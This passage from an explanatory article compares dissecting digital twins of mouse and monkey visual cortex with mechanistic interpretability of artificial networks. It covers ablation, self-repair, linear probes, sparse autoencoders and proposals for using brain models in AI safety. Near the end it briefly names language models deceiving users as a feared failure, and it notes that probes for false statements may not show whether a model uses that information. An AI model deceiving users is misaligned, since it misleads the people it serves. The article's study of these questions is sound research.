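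Jonas and Kording acknowledge several limits to the comparison. Brains evolved, have many types of cell and work in parallel, and the study tested what they call the "naïve use" of each method. The simulation covered only the start of each game, and they think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* raises the deeper objection that engineers can describe a chip module by module, but nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether the brain has a hierarchy that such a description could capture.

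Donkey Kong and Space Invaders differ mostly in the program in the game cartridge, so even a perfect account of the chip would not explain either game. Training, by contrast, stores much of what a surrogate network does in its own weights, so dissection has a better chance of explaining it. The chip example is still a reason for caution about single findings, because a tuned unit, a harmful lesion or a readable dimension may be real without playing the role that a researcher assigns to it.

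### Checks for a claim about the brain

Suppose a researcher finds a group of hidden units in a twin of mouse V1 that seems to detect boundaries between textures, and claims that the mouse has a similar circuit. The following checks run roughly from least to most demanding.

1. Retrain the network, first from new random starting weights and then with new architectures. If the group recurs across starting weights, it is not an accident of one training run. If it also recurs across architectures, no single design is responsible. The comparison should ignore the order and scale of the units, which training can change freely. Agreement still leaves open a bias that all the networks share. A network that predicts the neurons equally well without the group would show that the mechanism is sufficient but not necessary. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing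 visual perception in humans and machines*, make this distinction in a case study of visual reasoning, where feedback turned out to be less essential than earlier work had suggested.

2. Run the same analysis on an untrained network. If the group appears only after training, the researcher can credit the training. If it is already there, the architecture or the analysis produced it, and the fit to neurons is not evidence for it. That would not prove the claim false, because the brain may have a similar built-in structure. Wang and Ponce (2025), in *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, discuss evidence that convolutional networks may reflect principles of the brain's visual processing even before training.

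3. Test the twin's predictions on unfamiliar stimuli, in this case artificial textures with and without boundaries. Success justifies using the twin for in silico experiments on stimuli of that kind, but it supports the twin's outputs and not its hidden units. Public benchmarks have begun to include such tests. The competition described in *Retrospective for the Dynamic Sensorium Competition* (Turishcheva and colleagues, 2024) scored models of mouse visual cortex separately on natural videos and on stimuli outside the training distribution.

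4. Search for stimuli on which rival models disagree. If one model uses boundary detectors and another uses only local texture, most natural images may not distinguish them. When the two predict 5 and 6 spikes, it takes about 22 showings for the difference to reach twice the standard error, assuming Poisson noise. When they predict 4 and 12, a single showing will usually be enough. The result allows the researcher to reject the model that fails, but the winner is only the better of those tested. Models with exactly equivalent outputs, like the two in the table of striped patterns, will never disagree on any stimulus.

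5. Test the claim in the animal. Recordings can confirm a prediction about particular neurons, and they avoid the circularity of judging a finding with the twin that produced it. Existing data sometimes allow a partial test. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, the skewness of each neuron's predicted responses correlated with the skewness of its recorded responses at 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4, which supports the twins' ranking of neurons by sparseness but not their value for each one. For the boundary circuit, showing that the output neurons respond to boundaries would not be enough. The experimenter would have to find cells that behave like the hidden units, silence them, and see whether the neurons' responses to boundaries change as the model predicts. That result would support a claim about the mouse's circuit, although only for the cells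 and stimuli tested.

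## Carrying the methods and findings over to artificial networks

Neuroscientists dissect a surrogate network to learn about a brain, so they have to check whether their findings also hold in the brain. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how artificial networks work inside, don't need this step because they want to understand the network itself. If silencing a hidden unit changes an image classifier's answers, that is a finding about the classifier, and they don't have to look for a matching cell.

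Researchers can also study an artificial network in ways that no physiologist can study an animal. They can read every weight and activation without noise, copy activity from one word's position to another, and delete or swap whole layers, as Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) point out in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap for how neuroscience could make AI safer.

Two networks can produce the same outputs but differ inside. With complete access to an artificial network, researchers avoid this ambiguity because they study the network itself and can read its weights. They can still describe its activity in more than one way, as the differences between small and large sparse autoencoders show.

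The methods are harder to apply to large language models because of the models' scale and task. These models have billions of weights, while the first two layers of the salamander retina network have about 80,000. A vision researcher can also show stripes at every angle and know the set is complete, but nobody has a complete list of the ways text can vary.

### Tools that neuroscience supplied

Early work on InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, resembled Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on visual neurons. Mineault and colleagues describe how researchers found units that seemed to prefer curves, then drew curves at many angles and degrees of bend and plotted each unit's tuning. The researchers then ran a test that physiologists could not run on a brain, writing a set of weights by hand to carry out the computation they thought they had found. The hand-built circuit reproduced the main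 results.

Researchers adapted lesioning to artificial networks as ablation, which sets a unit's activity to zero. Sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field used to explain the receptive fields of V1 simple cells, led to the sparse autoencoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, describes sparse autoencoders as built directly on that work. By mid-2024, researchers were using them to extract features from language models with billions of parameters.

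Similarity analysis has a close relative in AI research called centred kernel alignment. Let X and Y hold two networks' responses to the same stimuli, with a row for each stimulus, a column for each unit, and each unit's average subtracted. The linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Identical arrangements score 1. The made-up networks A and B, which gave different weight to the orientation and width of stripes, score 32/257, or 0.12. Representational similarity analysis gave −0.44 or 0.50 for the same pair, depending on whether the distances were ranked. A statement that two networks are similar therefore means little without the name of the measure, whether or not one of the networks is a brain.

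The two fields also came to use some of the same tools independently. Barez and colleagues mention that Elman used principal component analysis in 1991 to follow a recurrent network's hidden state as it processed a sentence word by word. That was more than twenty years before Mante and colleagues tracked the state of monkey prefrontal cortex in a similar way.

### Tools that AI research sent back

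Computer scientists developed path-integrated attribution to explain the outputs of artificial networks, and Tanaka and colleagues used it to explain a retina's response to a missing flash. Researchers used gradient ascent on the pixels to find what the units of image classifiers respond to before anyone used it to find the input that most excites a biological neuron. Automated description is the most recent of these methods to reach neuroscience. Language models already label the features that sparse autoencoders find in other language models, and Lad and colleagues had one describe model neurons of monkey V1 and V4.

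In neuroscience, unlike in AI research, experimenters can test these tools by showing the resulting images to an animal. Feature synthesis has done fairly well in such tests in mice, but the written descriptions of neurons have not yet been tested this way.

Mineault and colleagues wrote in late 2024 that insights from mechanistic interpretability had not yet influenced much neuroscience research. This seems to be changing, as researchers applied sparse autoencoders and automated descriptions to brain models in 2025 and 2026.

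### Units that compare fine and coarse patterns

For findings, the clearest candidate for something that artificial and biological networks share is a response to a change in spatial frequency. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, describe fifteen units in one layer of InceptionV1, about a third of the way through the network. Each responds when an image has a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. The team had not expected to find such units, and used three methods to check what they respond to:

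- They synthesised images to excite each unit, including sets of images made as varied as possible. The contrast between fine and coarse remained in all of them.
- They looked at the training photographs that excited the units most. Many showed a textured object in focus against a blurred background, such as a hummingbird's head feathers. Others had no object boundary at the change in frequency, as in the text of a watermark.
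- They drew patterns with a different frequency on each side, then varied the angle of the dividing line and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit preferred a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle.

The team then used the weights to work out how the network builds these detectors. The inputs from the previous layer fell into two groups, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to coarse textures, and all the detectors used the same two groups. To confirm this, the team split the weights with a method called non-negative matrix factorisation. In simplified form, the weight from input unit c at position (x, y) is

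W_c(x, y) ≈ h_c · A(x, y) + l_c · B(x, y)

The numbers h_c and l_c, which cannot be negative, measure how far the input belongs to the fine group and the coarse group. The maps A and B give the weight of each group at each position, and they can be positive or negative. In these detectors B was close to −A. Wherever fine texture excites a detector, coarse texture inhibits it, and the reverse. If H(x, y) and L(x, y) are the total activity of the fine and coarse groups, the detector therefore computes roughly

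r = max(0, Σ A(x, y) · [H(x, y) − L(x, y)])

In an example with only two positions, A is 1 on the left and −1 on the right. A fine texture gives H − L = 1 and a coarse one gives −1. An image that is fine on the left and coarse on the right produces 1 + 1 = 2. The reversed image produces −2, which the threshold turns into 0. A uniform texture of either kind also produces 0, because the two sides cancel.

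InceptionV1 passes signals through a narrow set of channels before this layer, which is already a kind of factorisation and could have made the two groups look cleaner than they are. But the team found similar groups in other networks without that bottleneck.

The next layer uses the detectors mainly to find object boundaries. Of that layer's 20 units with the strongest connections from the detectors, eight help to detect boundaries of some kind. Their responses mostly don't depend on which side has the finer detail, and they combine the change in frequency with other evidence, such as edges and differences in colour. Schubert and colleagues therefore say that a high-low frequency detector is not itself a boundary detector.

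The article reports similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. A version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places instead of objects also contained some candidates, so the units are unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, the article describes no test on untrained networks, and all of these networks learned from photographs.

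### How close the match with mouse V1 is

In the two-part receptive fields of mouse V1, the part that accepts any crop of a texture usually prefers finer detail than the part that needs a fixed pattern. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* notes that this closely resembles the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks, and suggests that biological and artificial visual systems may use the same feature to find boundaries. Schubert and colleagues speculated in 2021 that natural vision might also use frequency as a cue.

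The match between the two systems is good evidence that a contrast between fine and coarse is useful for seeing, because one system learned to name objects in photographs, the other evolved in an animal, and neither was explicitly set up to detect that contrast. The match is much weaker evidence that they compute the contrast in the same way, because they differ in several respects.

The classifier's inputs respond to fine or coarse texture at almost any orientation, so its detectors should tolerate a change of pattern on both sides. The mouse neurons tolerate it on only one side, and the texture swaps showed that even there the response depends on which texture is used. The texture part also affects the response more than the fixed part does. Blanking out the texture part of the most exciting input cut the response to 33%, while blanking out the fixed part cut it only to 74%.

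Orientation is another difference. In the test with striped birds, some model neurons responded most to a boundary where only the orientation changed. A unit that only compares frequencies would not be expected to respond most to that image.

The photographs may also explain some of the resemblance. Cameras blur whatever is out of focus, so photographs often have fine detail on the object and little behind it. InceptionV1 learned from ImageNet photographs, and the twins learned from mouse responses to ImageNet photographs. The two-part images excited real neurons in mice, so the two parts are not an artifact of the twins. However, the link to the edges of objects still depends on evidence from the twins and bird photographs.

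Three experiments could undermine the match:

1. Show both systems the same images. Researchers could run the striped birds through InceptionV1, and show mice Schubert and colleagues' patterns while varying the ratio of the two frequencies. If a larger ratio excited the classifier's units but made little difference to the mouse neurons, the resemblance would be superficial.
2. Train a classifier on images that are sharp throughout. If the detectors disappeared, photographic blur would explain them, and the mouse neurons would need a different explanation.
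3. Trace the inputs to a two-part neuron in the mouse whose wiring researchers have mapped. If the mouse used the classifier's circuit, cells that prefer fine textures would excite the neuron from one side and cells that prefer coarse textures would excite it from the other.

Existing wiring data are too sparse for the third experiment. The mouse study could use only 19 sending neurons, with 706 connected pairs. It found that a receiving neuron tends to tolerate more variation than the neuron that sends to it. On the study's scale of tolerance, the average increase was 0.16 for connected pairs and 0.14 for pairs that ran close together without connecting. This fits the old idea that the cortex builds tolerant neurons from less tolerant ones, but the difference is small and isn't direct evidence about frequency. The study also leaves open whether monkeys or other primates have such neurons.

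### Whether image classifiers consolidate

Cowley and colleagues found that the compact models of monkey V4 share similar early filters, then "consolidate" them in different ways to give each neuron its own selectivity. The high-low frequency detectors look a little like this, because all fifteen combine the same two groups of inputs in different spatial arrangements.

That resemblance does not test consolidation, because every unit in a classifier's layer draws on the same earlier layers by design, which guarantees some sharing. The striking result in V4 was that each separately compressed model needed many early filters but only a few late ones.

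A fair test would treat a unit in an image classifier as if it were a V4 neuron. Researchers would distil a small network to predict only that unit's responses, prune it by the same procedure, and count the filters left in each layer. They would repeat this for many units and for an untrained classifier. If the sharp drop in filters appeared only after training, classifiers would seem to consolidate as the V4 models do. If it also appeared in untrained networks, the compression procedure would be the likely cause, and the V4 result would need to be re-examined.

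### What silencing can and cannot show

Neuroscientists have also learned how easily an experiment on a network can mislead them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that AI researchers keep running into problems that neuroscientists faced decades earlier.

One of their examples comes from zebra finches. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain song area, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but it recovers after a while if they destroy the area permanently. Sudden silencing disturbs other areas that receive signals from the silenced one, so its effects exaggerate what the area itself contributes to song.

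Language models can produce the opposite error. After a researcher ablates an attention head, a component that moves information between words, later components may partly make up for the loss. Suppose a model's support for the right next word is

y = a + max(0, 2 − a)

where a is the contribution of one head and the second term is a backup. If a is 3, the backup contributes nothing and y is 3. Removing the head brings in the backup, and y falls only to 2. The ablation suggests that the head contributed 1, when it had supplied the whole 3. Hu and colleagues report that the amount of this self-repair varies from one input to another, so no fixed correction would put the estimate right.

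Experiments that silence several parts at once can reveal such backups. During the delay before a mouse makes a planned movement, the anterior lateral motor cortex holds the plan on both sides of the brain. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the delay ended. Either side could hold the plan and restore the other, which silencing one side alone would not have established. Ablating pairs of components in a language model follows the same logic, but the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 499,500 in a model with 1,000 attention heads.

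Even when removing a component has a real effect, that effect does not show what the component does. Removing an attention head could reduce accuracy whether the head finds the right word or merely keeps later layers working. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed operation beforehand and using it to predict which intermediate quantities should change, when they should change, and which should stay the same.

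### Readable but unused information in language models

A linear probe can decode information that a network never uses, and the same is true of brains. In people, researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the visual system, but Hu and colleagues point out that only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models encode grammatical properties that their training task does not require, and a probe's accuracy does not reliably indicate how much a property matters to the model's behaviour. This is a practical problem for safety, because a probe that detects false statements from a model's hidden activity does not show that the model uses that information when it chooses its answer.

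Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Marks and colleagues traced circuits in language models through sparse features instead of the models' original components. Such circuits are easier to read, but sparse features do not remove the problem, because they may not recur when the autoencoder is retrained. Given the results of Gerasimov and colleagues, a claim about a group of features is safer than a claim about one. Similarly, a claim about the algorithm a circuit carries out is safer than a claim about its components. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithm a language model uses can stay fairly constant over training and across model sizes while the components that carry it out change.

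Researchers can check a feature in a language model by amplifying it and watching the output, which they cannot do in most brains. Anthropic's "Golden Gate Claude" was a language model with one sparse feature turned up, and it kept bringing conversations back to the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that the feature could influence what the model wrote, but not how the unaltered model used it, because the amplified activity may have been far outside the feature's normal range.

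### The case for using brain models in AI safety

Mineault and colleagues propose two ways in which dissecting brain models could help with AI safety. The more direct is to make AI more robust. Changing a photograph so slightly that a person wouldn't notice can make a classifier label a chihuahua as a microwave. People are much harder to fool. If researchers could build an accurate model of a sensory system and work out what makes it robust, they might be able to build the same property into AI. Dissecting brain models could also improve the tools for inspecting AI systems, so that auditors can look for dangerous behaviour that ordinary tests miss and engineers can correct it.

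The first step, building accurate twins, looks feasible. By extrapolating from published studies, Mineault and colleagues estimate that capturing 80% of the explainable variance in responses to natural images would take about 3 hours of recording for macaque V1, 8 for mouse V1 and 26 for macaque V4. They expect shared cores to reduce the recording time needed for each new animal.

Some evidence also suggests that neural data can make classifiers more robust. In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier both to name objects and to match the responses of about 8,000 mouse V1 neurons, and its accuracy on noisy images rose by 22.5%. However, most such studies compared their networks with ordinary classifiers rather than with ones built to resist attack.

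Mineault and colleagues compared matching a brain's activity with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked examples. They did this in a simulation where a robust artificial network stood in for the brain. A student network trained only on the robust network's labels was right 45% of the time under attack. Training it to also match the robust network's internal activity raised this to 62%. Adversarial training reached 68%, and adding the matching to that gained at most one more percentage point. When the team added noise to the internal activity to mimic real recordings, the benefit of matching shrank and eventually vanished. A twin could help by removing the noise, but the team concludes that the results leave only a "rather narrow direct path" from neural data to robust AI.

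In the monkey tests of the compact V4 models, slightly altered photographs greatly changed the firing of V4 neurons. Single neurons can evidently be quite sensitive to images designed to change their firing, even if the monkey still recognises the object. If robustness arises from the whole population or from later areas, copying the tuning of individual V4 neurons may not reproduce it in an artificial network. Mineault and colleagues name the lack of recordings made during adversarial attacks as a bottleneck.

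The Enigma Project, which is building a large model of the mouse and primate visual system, has related but broader aims. Stanford's *Marlowe Computing Spotlight* describes the model as a tool for neuroscience and a source of more efficient designs for computer vision. Simons Foundation's *Andreas Tolias*, a profile of the project's leader, adds the aim of designing AI that is smarter, more efficient and "inherently interpretable". Tolias also co-wrote the safety roadmap, which gives preference to approaches that improve safety without greatly increasing capability. Interpretability would help with safety, but greater intelligence and efficiency are gains in capability. The project's models predict the responses of mouse neurons well, but this is not yet evidence of gains in safety or capability.

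### What vision models can teach about language models

Someone who accepts all the results on vision could still doubt that they matter for the AI systems people worry about most. A twin of V1 predicts firing rates from images, while a language model produces text from text. The failures people fear from language models, such as deceiving users, have no obvious counterpart in a neuron's response to stripes.

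Some differences that Mineault and colleagues list support this view. Many of neuroscience's best tools analyse recurrent dynamics or cope with noisy, partial recordings, but most language models are transformers without that kind of recurrence, and researchers can record them completely. Units that respond to a single concept are also uncommon in language models, where estimates of their share range from 0 to 35%. Mineault and colleagues concede that AI researchers may already have absorbed many of neuroscience's useful ideas.

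The visual cortex may also be the wrong part of the brain to study for this purpose. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne support brain mapping as a route to safer AI, but they call the pieces of cortex mapped so far "strategically insufficient". Those pieces leave out the deeper structures involved in reward, self-control and social behaviour, and studying these structures might show how to give an AI system better goals. According to Mineault and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes similarly regards what the adult cortex has learned as too complex to decipher directly, and would study the innate drives that guide its learning.

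The case against carrying over findings is strong. A boundary between fine and coarse textures is useless in a language model, and nothing learned about mouse V1 predicts what a particular attention head does. The case is much weaker for methods, because researchers have already carried them from one kind of network to another. Sparse autoencoders grew out of a theory of simple cells in V1, and researchers adapted the circuit analysis first used on InceptionV1 to language models. The warnings about silencing and decoding also apply to any network, whatever its inputs.

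Better methods do not automatically make AI safer. Barez and colleagues find it unclear whether current mechanistic approaches can address the most serious failures, including those that behavioural tests handle badly, and they warn that partial understanding could create false confidence. To show a safety benefit from brain models in particular, researchers would have to use neural data to build a network that resists attacks clearly better than adversarially trained networks do, or use a tool developed on a surrogate to find a dangerous fault in an AI system that other tests had missed.
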